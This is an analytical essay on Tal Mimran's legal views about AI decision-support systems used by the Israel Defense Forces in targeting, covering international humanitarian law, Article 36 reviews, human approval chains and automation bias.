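# Tal Mimran on human judgment and accountability in AI-assisted military targeting

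## Tal Mimran, the Israeli targeting systems and the rules on attack

Tal Mimran is an Israeli international lawyer who writes about how international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, applies when artificial intelligence (AI) helps an army choose targets. He accepts such systems on three conditions: the state reviews the system's legality before soldiers rely on it, a human commander decides on every attack, and someone can explain the decision and answer for it. Until states agree on new rules, he would apply the existing rules of IHL. His main case study is the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which used AI in its 2021 operation in Gaza and on a far larger scale in the war that began in October 2023.

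Mimran is an associate professor at Zefat Academic College, a research fellow at the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center and a senior research fellow at the Tachlith Institute, a policy centre. According to the author note to his article *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* (2026), he also worked as a Justice Ministry lawyer, appearing for Israel before the UN's human rights bodies, and as a reservist he gave the head of the IDF's southern command, which covers Gaza, legal advice on operations. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, says that he worked for the government on targeting during earlier operations. Few academics who write on this subject have done that work. But he used to advise the army he describes, and much of his account of its current practice relies on what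 the IDF has published about itself.

He has set out his views in five texts. Three have co-authors, so the views in them are not his alone.

- March 2023, with Lior Weinstein: *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023), on Articles of War, a blog of the US Military Academy at West Point. Israeli officers had just told the press that they were using AI tools, and the two lawyers called the announcements premature and asked for a legal review.
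- December 2023, an interview: PKU Financial Review's *How to regulate AI-Influenced Weapons?* (2023). Mimran argues for a human in every AI-driven operation, and doubts that this will be enough while the systems cannot explain their output.
- February 2024, with Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco: *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), also on Articles of War. The four set out to correct press accounts of what the Israeli systems do, and to say which legal worries remain.
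- April 2024, with Dahan: *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris. It responds to new allegations about the system known as Lavender and proposes human approval of every target, without exceptions.
- Winter 2026, alone: *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, in the periodical JUSTICE. This is his latest full statement, and it gathers the earlier arguments into one.

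The conditions hardly change across these texts, but the tone towards the IDF becomes more favourable. In 2023 Mimran and Weinstein thought the army was using trial and error on the battlefield, though they praised it for keeping humans in the decision. By 2026 Mimran was citing IDF procedure as an example of how to keep human control meaningful.

### What the four systems do

Mimran discusses four systems at length. He treats them mostly as decision support systems, meaning software that analyses data and makes recommendations to a human, who decides.

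The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is the best documented of these systems. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed it, and the army first used it in an operation in 2021. In a statement that it last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests that an analyst look more closely at physical objects with a greater potential link to an armed group. The data come from intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed, which can include satellite images, intercepted communications, reports from human sources and enemy documents.

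Brumfiel reports a flaw in that first use. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes US–Israeli military cooperation, found that the army had not kept the candidate targets its analysts had rejected. The Gospel therefore had plenty of examples of targets to train on but lacked examples of what analysts had ruled out. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president for policy, said in 2023 only that he hoped the army had fixed this.

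The attraction is speed. Mimran told Brumfiel that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that he thought the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. On those figures the software is somewhere between 50 and 120 times as fast. The comparison flatters it a little, since a suggestion still needs checking. By the IDF's count, it struck 1,500 targets in the 2021 fighting, about 200 of them from the Gospel, and more than 22,000 between 7 October and mid-December 2023. Brumfiel could not establish how many of the later ones began as a machine's suggestion. (*Beyond the Headlines* assigns the figure of 200 to the later war; Mimran and Dahan, two months afterwards, assign it to 2021.)

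The IDF's position is that the Gospel suggests only objects, but Mimran told Brumfiel that its recommendations could be anything from individual fighters to rocket launchers or command posts. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an object. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, quotes an earlier press allegation that the system recommends attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. A home is a physical object, but in such a case the army is interested in it because of the person inside.

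The accounts differ most on Lavender, which concerns people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 Magazine investigation that made the system widely known, describes an AI targeting system that the army used to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The IDF denied this. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The later IDF statement similarly describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects data points about operatives in Gaza, and says that an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target.

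Calling Lavender a "database" implies that the human starts the search. In Schmitt's example, an analyst has an intercepted call about a planned rocket attack, queries Lavender about the suspect whose phone it was, and gets back every data point the army has collected on him. In the press version, the software generates the name and the human checks it. Ben Daniel (2026) still gave that version in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published in +972 on 30 November 2026, which described Gazans whom the software had reduced to scores on a list.

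Calling a system a database settles little, because a database can also hold scores or feed a program that ranks the people in it. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is more substantial, but outsiders cannot test it without access to the software. Schmitt largely accepts the IDF's account, but says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses either system. The army's publicity also does little to support its account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

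Mimran has moved towards the IDF's wording on Lavender. In April 2024 Mimran and Dahan wrote that the system is designed to mark suspected operatives as potential targets, and that other officers and lawyers examine the result later. In 2026 Mimran quoted the IDF's "general-purpose database" definition without adding a description of his own. He may now think the IDF's version is more accurate, but he cites no new evidence for it beyond the IDF's statement.

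Fire Factory works mostly on targets the army already has. It analyses large datasets, including records of targets that commanders previously authorised, to calculate how much ammunition a strike needs, propose timing, and rank and allocate the targets. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, dates the system's first combat use to the 2021 operations against Gaza. Mimran's descriptions of it vary. *Beyond the Headlines* lists the planning functions and places the system in two phases of the targeting cycle, target development and capabilities analysis, whereas in 2026 Mimran writes that it proposes potential targets for airstrikes. The earlier description is more specific and probably more reliable. Even in that planning role, the system has some influence over which targets the air force hits first, because it ranks them.

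Fire Weaver, from the Israeli arms company Rafael, operates closest to the moment of firing. It takes in data from sensors in the field and matches each target to a shooter based on location, line of sight, available ammunition and the likely effect. Mimran and Dahan say its aims are precision, less harm to civilians and fewer friendly-fire accidents.

### The three rules on attack

In a hypothetical case, the Gospel flags a two-storey house as a Hamas command post. An intercepted call and a nine-day-old drone video place a battalion commander on the ground floor, and a family of six lives upstairs.

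The officer approving the strike must first decide whether the house is a military objective. Under the rule of distinction, an army may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A house is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A house from which a battalion commander runs operations qualifies because of its use. If he moved out last week, it probably no longer qualifies, even if the flag was accurate on the day of the video.

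In the IDF's view, the army may target a fighter even if he only sleeps there, because it counts identified members of an organised armed group as lawful targets, along with anyone who takes a direct part in hostilities. His presence does not make his family lawful targets.

If the house really is a command post, the attacker must still take the family upstairs into account. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for weighing six lives against the disruption of command. The test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided on the information available, so the actual death toll, whether high or low, does not settle whether the attack was lawful. Mimran takes this standard from a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia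 for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. He also uses it for his main legal argument, that IHL gives no basis for letting a machine select and attack a target alone because a reasonable military commander is a human being.

The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to take constant care to spare civilians. In the invented case, that means replacing the nine-day-old video with more recent information, finding out when the family goes out, and considering a smaller weapon that would damage only the ground floor. The duty applies even when the expected harm would not be excessive. If a midnight strike would kill six people and a noon strike none, and the army can wait without losing the target, striking at midnight can breach the duty even though it passes the proportionality test.

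The Gospel and Lavender mostly provide information for the first of these judgments. Schmitt argues that they also help with verification because they give analysts the relevant intelligence quickly, and he thinks failing to use them would, at least arguably, sometimes breach the duty of precautions. Mimran and Dahan are more guarded, and concede that a fast flow of targets, with little time to review each one, may fall short of the same duty. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm. Fire Factory and Fire Weaver bear on the choice of weapon, timing and shooter, which are matters of precaution as well as efficiency. In the published descriptions, software never decides whether civilian harm would be excessive.

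All three rules apply to one attack at a time, and Ben Daniel bases an objection on this. If software supplies thousands of targets, officers can approve each strike on its own terms while the strikes together devastate a territory. The article cites a UN satellite analysis which found that about 78 percent of all structures in Gaza had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025. That figure covers damage from every cause, so it doesn't show how much of the destruction depended on AI, but the legal objection doesn't rely on it. The IDF replies to its critics that its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike, but the objection concerns the total destruction and applies even if the army carries out every assessment. Mimran's conditions don't answer it either, because they also apply to a particular system or decision.

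### Israel's treaty position

The modern wording of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to it, but much of its content binds them as customary international law, which consists of general state practice that states accept as legally required.

On distinction, Schmitt notes that Israel accepts the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of the Protocol as an accurate statement of customary law. He also treats the duty to take feasible steps to verify a target as customary, and Mimran and Dahan call the whole principle of precautions customary. Proportionality is customary law too, and the IDF says it is obliged to assess proportionality in each attack. The IDF and its critics therefore largely agree that these rules apply to the army, but disagree about whether it has followed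 them.

The duty to review new weapons and means of warfare, in Article 36 of the same treaty, is less clearly binding on Israel. Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco call its status as customary law doubtful. Such a review is the first of Mimran's three conditions, and this doubt makes it the one Israel is least clearly obliged to meet.

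## Reviewing a targeting system before it is used

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The review covers the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state, so it can include human rights law and environmental law as well as IHL.

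Reviewers assess the normal or expected use of a system and can attach conditions to their approval, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006). The army then writes these conditions into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it works.

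Buchan thinks a light review is enough while a project is only a study, but that development requires a closer one. A state that buys a finished system must do its own review, whatever the manufacturer says about legality. That would matter for Fire Weaver, which Rafael developed. The Protocol leaves the review procedure to each state, and many seem not to have one. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, while the Protocol has more than 170 parties.

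### Why software that only recommends needs a review

Mimran's argument starts from the difference between a weapon and a means of warfare. On Articles of War, Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco describe a weapon as an offensive capability that can injure or kill people or damage objects. Means of warfare are a wider class that includes the equipment, systems and platforms armies use to facilitate military operations. The four conclude that the Gospel is not a weapon, because it injures nobody and commanders can ignore it. But it facilitates attacks by suggesting targets, which makes it a means of warfare, and Article 36 covers those too. Two months later, Mimran and Dahan applied the same reasoning to Fire Factory, Fire Weaver and Lavender.

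The definition is loose enough to include a fuel lorry, which also facilitates military operations but doesn't need a legal review. Buchan uses a narrower test, under which equipment is a means of warfare if it has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. This test excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate, but it includes the Gospel and Lavender because they help people find enemy fighters and structures. For Buchan, it makes no difference that humans take the final decision. Mimran's conclusion therefore holds under the narrower test too. It also holds despite the dispute over what Lavender is, because even a database that analysts query about a suspect supplies information for targeting.

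According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a component is part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the process between identifying a rocket and firing at it. With the Gospel, several people are involved between the system's suggestion and a bombing, so it would probably not need review under the American approach. Fire Weaver, which links sensors to shooters, would be the most likely of the four Israeli systems to need review.

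### Whether Israel has a duty to review

Because Israel has not joined the Protocol, Mimran looks to the right to life for the duty. Israel is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects that right. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets the right in *General Comment No. 36* (2019). Under paragraph 65, states that develop or acquire weapons or means of warfare "must always consider their impact on the right to life". Mimran reads this as a call for preventive assessment, including a legal review.

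The Committee's wording supports a weaker claim than Mimran's. The paragraph does not use the word "review", although a footnote cites Article 36, and considering an impact is less demanding than determining whether something is lawful. The Committee is stricter about autonomous weapons. It says states should not develop or use them until someone has established that their use is lawful, but this would not cover the Gospel, which by Mimran's own classification is not an autonomous weapon.

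Mimran and his co-authors conceded on Articles of War in 2024 that the general comment is "not obligating per se", and called it a suggested interpretation that drew some controversy. They also noted Israel's hesitance to accept that human rights law applies alongside IHL in armed conflict, a premise on which the whole argument depends. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018) records that, at the session that adopted the text on new weapons, the Committee's chair, Yuji Iwasawa, warned members not to introduce new obligations for states.

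Yuval Shany, the member who led the drafting of the general comment, is an Israeli lawyer who later wrote a book chapter with Mimran. According to a book review, *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* (2023), the two argued that Article 36 requires states to take privacy into account when they evaluate military technology. The Gospel can draw on intercepted communications, so such a review would examine the surveillance behind a recommendation as well as the strikes that follow. Because Mimran's co-author helped write the general comment, it is not quite independent support when Mimran cites it.

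Buchan's evidence supports the doubt that Mimran and his co-authors expressed about whether Article 36 reflects customary law. Among states outside the Protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to carry out reviews. The United States does so as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 is customary law. Israel has praised such reviews without calling them obligatory.

Buchan's basis for review looks firmer. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, to which Israel is a party, requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan argues that a state cannot do this without checking new means of warfare before its troops use them. The resulting duty is narrower than Article 36, because it starts only before deployment and covers only IHL, but Mimran's first condition requires little more. In 2023, Mimran and Weinstein also argued in general terms on Articles of War that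 a state that must not use unlawful means should check its means in advance. That is sensible, but it leaves the state free to decide what counts as checking.

### The three-stage test on the Gospel

Mimran and Dahan propose a three-stage review and briefly apply it to the Israeli systems. The first stage covers specific prohibitions. No treaty bans military AI, and they find no customary ban either, so the Gospel passes this stage.

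Their reasoning is weak on the next part of the review, the general prohibitions of international law. They clear the Gospel and Fire Factory because the tools "merely support decision-making processes", but that support is the reason for having a review at all. The Gospel counts as a means of warfare because it influences which buildings the army attacks, so that influence can't also excuse it from the general rules. In their favor, a recommendation by itself harms no one, IHL prohibits unlawful attacks rather than unlawful suggestions, and each attack is supposed to get its own legal assessment. These points would justify approving the Gospel with conditions, but they don't justify skipping the examination.

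Lawand describes this stage differently. Reviewers test the means of warfare, together with the way the army expects to use it, against the general rules, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the rule of proportionality. For the Gospel, that means reviewing the software along with the analysts, lawyers and commanders who handle its suggestions, at the speed the army expects of them in a war. A reviewer would want to know how many suggestions reach each analyst in a day, how long a proper check takes, and how many of the suggested buildings are homes. Mimran and Dahan's worry about speed and the duty of precautions belongs at this stage, because that duty is a general rule, but they don't return to it when they apply the test. In 2023, Mimran and Weinstein had wanted a stricter review, one that would verify whether the tools were indiscriminate or caused disproportionate harm to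 civilians.

No reviewer can decide in advance whether a future strike will be proportionate, and Lawand accepts that commanders mostly apply such rules case by case. But reviewers can still identify a system that makes compliance harder. Buchan identifies one in Where's Daddy?, Israeli software that tracks suspects to their homes. Because its purpose creates a clear risk to the people who live with the suspect, Buchan would require a careful estimate of civilian harm before any attack, and would use the review to remind commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. A comparable condition for the Gospel might limit how old the imagery used for a strike can be. In the invented case of the house with a family upstairs, such a limit would have stopped an officer from relying on a nine-day-old video.

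The last stage is the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. It keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a situation. Mimran and Dahan cite the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 called the clause an effective means of addressing changes in military technology. They do not say how the clause applies to the Gospel, and then propose a ban on AI systems that decide without human input.

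Lawyers disagree about whether a system can fail this stage at all. Some treat the clause as a rule in its own right, so that a weapon that offends against humanity is unlawful even if no treaty mentions it. Buchan finds that state practice does not support this view and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States has likewise said that the clause prohibits no particular weapon. If Buchan and the United States are right, the clause cannot support Mimran's ban, although he also argues for the ban from the standard of the reasonable military commander. The dispute matters little for the Gospel because a human does decide, so the outcome of the test depends almost entirely on the general prohibitions.

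### What the 2026 article adds

In his 2026 article in *JUSTICE*, Mimran asks for four things that the 2024 test mostly left out of the review: a team from several disciplines, explanations that people can understand, checks for bias before and after deployment, and training. He gives each a sentence or two and doesn't say what would count as failing.

Lawand lists law, medicine, arms technology and the environment among the relevant disciplines. For the Gospel, data scientists and intelligence analysts would matter more than doctors. Buchan thinks the lawyer in charge must understand how the developers trained and tested the system, but does not have to be a computer scientist. The lawyer therefore needs to ask for the test results and for someone who can answer questions about them. If the file contains only the developer's accuracy figure, and nobody on the team can explain how the developer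 measured it, the review has failed on this point whatever its verdict.

The demand for explanations responds to the black-box problem, where users cannot find out why a system produced a given output, which can also obstruct an investigation after a strike. Buchan points out that a system may do very well in tests without anyone knowing why, in which case its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". According to Mimran and Dahan, the IDF's answer is that the Gospel gives the intelligence researcher the information behind each recommendation in an understandable form. This lets the researcher check the evidence, but it may not reveal why the software ranked one building above another. In *JUSTICE*, Mimran wants commanders to know which data feed a system, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable. A reviewer could test for that by giving analysts a batch of old recommendations,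 some known to be wrong, and asking for the reason behind each. If the analysts can list the sources but can't pick out the bad recommendations, the explanations are not good enough.

Mimran is inconsistent about how strictly to require explainability. He writes in *JUSTICE* that states must, without compromise, be able to "stand behind and explain every decision", but in the passage on reviews he asks for explainability only "when possible". Perhaps he means that the commander must always have an explanation, even if the software's output can't be explained. That works only if the commander has good reasons apart from the software's recommendation. Under Buchan's clearer rule, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers restrict it to defensive tasks or stable environments, or require direct human control.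 If that is still inadequate, they refuse approval. Humans already control the Gospel, so a restriction would have to limit where or how much the army uses it.

Mimran uses "algorithmic bias" to mean that a system's output favours a certain group, usually because that group is overrepresented in the training data. A reviewer would ask what is missing from the data as well as what is in it. Asking this should have exposed the Gospel's reported flaw in 2021, when the training data lacked the targets that analysts had rejected. The reviewer would also ask for error rates by district and by type of building, because an overall average can hide differences between them. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, ten of them apartment blocks, and gets five wrong, all of them apartment blocks. It is 95 percent accurate overall but only 50 percent accurate for apartment blocks. After deployment, the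 army would compare the suggestions with what its strikes actually hit. Errors that cluster in one place or one kind of building would suggest that the review had missed something. Enemies can also cause errors, and Buchan mentions the possibility of altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport.

Training is the easiest of these to test. Mimran and Dahan want technical, ethical and legal training for operators and for those who rely on the system's output. In 2026, Mimran adds simulations that teach commanders to recognise anomalies. A reviewer would ask how trainees responded to bad recommendations in the simulations. If they approved nearly all of them, the training has not dealt with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

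Mimran allows that such a review might find AI to be a powerful tool for upholding IHL, because it helps a commander take in more sources in real time.

### When an approved system changes

Buchan argues that an approved system needs a new Article 36 review after a "material change", but that continuous review is unnecessary. Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, and Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability.

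Buchan's position is in tension with the same article's warning that systems that keep learning can develop behaviour nobody tested. An army won't notice a material change unless someone is looking for it. Mimran does not take a side, but his demand for bias checks after deployment requires some regular monitoring.

Even if the Gospel's code never changed between the 2021 operation and the far larger war that began in 2023, it is hard to say whether the system needed a new review. If analysts had less time for each check in that war, the British standard would probably require one because the use had changed. Under Buchan's standard, lawyers could argue for or against a new review.

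### Israel's own practice

Writing on Articles of War in March 2023, Mimran and Weinstein criticised the IDF for what looked like trial and error on the battlefield. They asked how anyone could justify trusting an AI tool with human lives when nobody could fully explain its conclusions. They discussed what a review should cover "should Israel decide to conduct" one, so they evidently assumed there had been none. They relied on a set of press interviews, which is thin evidence.

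Mimran still held this view in 2026, when he wrote in *JUSTICE* that the United States, "unlike Israel", uses review procedures without having joined the Protocol. Other sources contradict him. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), a Lieber Institute article on the Israeli defence industry, reports that Israel carries out reviews as a domestic practice, functionally similar to those under Article 36.

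The Israeli diplomat Maya Yaron described the procedure to a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in her *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). Binding IDF directives, she explained, require a legal review when the army develops or buys a weapon. A military lawyer conducts the review before the project is formally approved, consulting operational, technological and health experts. The lawyer asks whether soldiers can use the weapon discriminately, whether it is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts weapons of that kind. Any restrictions go into the army's operational directives. Israel (2019) again listed technical and legal review among the phases of developing autonomous weapons. Mimran's footnote in *JUSTICE* cites a 2002 article for his contrast with the United States. His sentence is wrong as a general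 statement about Israel, or at best long out of date.

A narrower version of the claim could still be true. Yaron was describing reviews of weapons and weapon systems, and the Lieber Institute article covers missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle and then dive onto a target. Neither deals with the Gospel, Lavender or Fire Factory. Yaron's questions also suit a bomb better than a recommendation tool. The Gospel does not itself injure anyone, no treaty bans it, and a careful officer can use it discriminately, so it would pass without anyone examining its training data or the speed of its output. The comparison with the United States doesn't support Mimran's argument here, because American reviews are also limited to weapons and weapon systems.

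Outsiders cannot tell whether the IDF has reviewed the Gospel in some other way, because states usually keep such reviews secret. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and reporting. Israel could contribute to that process without revealing any review's findings. In 2016 Yaron published the questions that its lawyers ask about weapons, and the IDF could do the same for software that recommends targets.

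## Deciding whether to attack a target that a system recommends

A system that passed its legal review can still recommend the wrong target, so Mimran's second condition is that a human commander decides on every attack. He derives this condition from the standard of the reasonable military commander. Because that commander is a human being, he argues, no AI system may select and attack a target on its own. Mimran and Dahan added in 2024 that the standards for evaluating a human commander do not apply to a computer.

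### Does the law require a human decision?

A standard for judging a decision doesn't determine who must make it or when. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone over an empty stretch of desert for an hour, with orders to destroy any tank it finds. The software picks the tank, but the officer decided to send the drone, and a court can ask whether a reasonable commander would have done so. Mimran's argument shows that there must be a human decision to judge under IHL, but not that this decision must come after the software has chosen a target.

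The treaty text supports him a little. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in Wolf (2025), *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, puts the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can't owe a duty, so this one falls on people. But the officer with the drone is also planning an attack, and over an empty desert she could probably verify targets in advance. In a city she mostly couldn't, because people go in and out of buildings after the launch. The case for a late human decision is strong there, but it rests more on the duty to take precautions than on the commander being human.

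Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, is a harder case for Mimran. In April 2024 he and Dahan ruled out systems that target individuals without human involvement. In 2026 he extended this to "individuals or objects", which would include a rocket in flight. *Beyond the Headlines*, which he co-wrote and cites in the 2026 article, classes Iron Dome as an autonomous weapon. Read literally, his 2026 sentence leaves no legal justification for Iron Dome, which he and Dahan praised for saving lives.

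He presumably doesn't mean that. If switching on the battery counts as human involvement, Iron Dome is lawful, but so is the drone over the desert. He could instead limit the rule to attacks that endanger people. A rocket has nobody aboard, so intercepting it poses little risk apart from falling debris. This change is better, but it makes the need for a human depend on the risk to civilians, which he doesn't mention in his argument from the reasonable commander.

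Mimran also gives practical reasons for involving a human, who can improve decisions, increase public trust and be held accountable. He adds that some people think a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. A human can improve a decision only by contributing something to it. Lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for involvement that amounts to a real decision, but they have not agreed on a definition. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves open how much is appropriate. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar (2026) questions whether the mere presence of a human who authorises an attack is the central safeguard. Mimran would probably agree, since he calls human control a discipline that an army has to maintain through its procedures and habits.

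### The approval chain

Mimran describes four stages between a recommendation and a strike. He doesn't assign the rules of IHL to them one by one, but in the invented case of the house with a family of six upstairs, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Analyst.** The IDF Intelligence Directorate's standing procedure sets out when and how to classify a person or object as a target, and only a trained, authorised analyst may do it. The analyst asks whether the ground floor really is a command post, which is a question of distinction. Precautions already apply, because the analyst has to verify the answer and should notice that the drone video is nine days old.
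2. **Intelligence officer.** An authorised officer approves or refuses the identification. This is a second check on distinction, usually with the same evidence.
3. **Target room.** Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers examine the proposal, and sometimes reject it. They consider the facts again as well as the law. Proportionality comes in here, because somebody has to weigh the six people upstairs against the value of the command post. So do the precautions that concern timing and choice of weapon.
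4. **Commander.** Only a military commander can take the final decision to use force, and he has to be satisfied on all three rules.

Mimran also writes that the "ultimate decision making" takes place in the target room, which seems to conflict with the commander having the final say. He may mean that the commander acts on the room's advice. He doesn't say whether a commander can overrule a lawyer there.

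Mimran and Dahan want every target, "without exceptions", to get both an examination in the target room and a separate approval from another authority in the chain of command. This rule is very demanding. In 2021 the Gospel also picked out moving targets as they appeared, as Brumfiel reported, and by November 2023 the army could send targets straight to ground commanders' phones through an app called Pillar of Fire. If a rocket crew will be gone in four minutes, there is little time to convene lawyers and engineers. Mimran and Dahan must either propose a faster procedure for such cases or accept that the crew gets away.

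In 2026 Mimran also advised commanders to treat the sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted calls only as a starting point, and then to apply their own experience and consider any particular vulnerabilities around the target. He wants commanders to train in simulations and to have technical experts whom they can ask about a system. He says the IDF already teaches its commanders to question a system's output.

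### Automation bias

Automation bias can affect even diligent analysts. An analyst who has checked forty recommendations and found them all sound has an understandable reason to hurry through the next one. Mimran and Dahan point out that IDF commanders are free to disregard the Gospel, but concede that the bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, under constant pressure to act.

Mimran was blunter in his interview with Brumfiel, saying that analysts under pressure will be more likely to accept the machine's recommendations whether or not they are correct, because "life will be much easier if we flow with the machine". He worried more about a machine that systematically misidentifies targets. Faulty software can repeat the same mistake across a whole city, unlike a tired analyst, whose mistakes are scattered.

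This weakens the protection that several approvals seem to offer. Suppose the analyst and the intelligence officer each catch nine out of ten bad recommendations. If they work independently, only one bad recommendation in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same misread intercept, the officer catches almost nothing that the analyst missed, and nearly ten in a hundred get through. Mimran and Dahan's separate approval therefore needs fresh evidence, or at least a reviewer who knows where the original evidence came from.

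A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 suggests that senior commanders often didn't know whether software was involved in a finding. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the reports' writers knew. The origin mattered because an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood key slang. For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't tell which conversations were about fruit. A commander who doesn't know that software was involved can hardly allow for automation bias or follow Mimran's advice to question the data.

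### How much time each target gets

By Mimran's estimates, twenty officers produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, which amounts to between 60 and 120 officer-days per target. If the same twenty had to check the Gospel's 200 suggestions in 10 to 12 days, they would have about one officer-day for each.

A day may be plenty, since much of the earlier work was searching rather than checking. But Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, described a steeper increase. He said analysts used to add 50 targets in Gaza a year and the machine generated 100 a day, which is 730 times the earlier rate. Mimran told the Post that AI is a game-changer for pace, but that he doesn't think it is one for quality. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise judged that the army had used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

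Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, published a similar calculation for lawyers on Opinio Juris. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran, who once advised at the southern command, had told Elliott that it had at most about 50 lawyers. Elliott assumed that some had not yet been mobilised, others had different duties and the rest worked in shifts, which left perhaps ten on targeting at any time. Each lawyer would then have 3.6 targets an hour, or about 17 minutes per target.

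The figure of ten lawyers is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If all 50 lawyers worked around the clock, they would have 83 minutes for each target. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated that there were two strikes a minute at the height of the bombing. At that rate, ten lawyers would have five minutes for each strike.

A bigger problem with treating this as a calculation about AI is that software may have suggested few of the 3,600 targets. According to the Post, the army began the war with a bank of targets it had built up over years, and turned to the Gospel when the bank ran low. A senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each entry in the bank, so many of the targets had probably been through a legal review before the war. But nobody could know from that review who was in a building on 9 October, and Elliott is right that the army needed new estimates of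 civilian harm before it struck.

Brian Cox, an academic who spent seven years as a military lawyer, objected in the comments under Elliott's article that not every target needs a lawyer's review. He said reviewing each file is good practice when there is time, but lawyers also train commanders to apply the law themselves, and in a war on the scale of Gaza an army may not have enough lawyers to review every file. Elliott answered that Israel relies on legal review when it defends its air strikes, and that the anger after 7 October called for stricter review than usual.

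Cox is probably right about the general law, since the rules on attack don't require a lawyer to review every file. But this doesn't defend Mimran's position, because Mimran and Dahan do demand legal advisers for every target. Cox's own experience also supports their demand. He said that concerns he raised in reviews had several times averted a strike that would undoubtedly have killed or injured civilians.

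Elliott and Cox also disagreed about whether the intelligence staff who find targets should work with the operations staff who plan strikes. Elliott wants a firewall between them, and was alarmed that Mimran and Dahan describe Fire Factory as merging the two phases. Cox said no such firewall exists and that separating the staffs would make strikes less accurate. Mimran's target room, where intelligence officers sit with engineers and lawyers, is closer to Cox's model.

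Analysts were less obviously short of time. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war. If half were on duty at once and all of them checked targets, 36 strikes an hour would allow about four hours of staff time for each strike. That estimate is generous, because some soldiers had other work and rejected suggestions also take time. Vetting reportedly took from three minutes to five hours, so some of the shortest checks may have been due to pressure and orders as much as to a lack of people.

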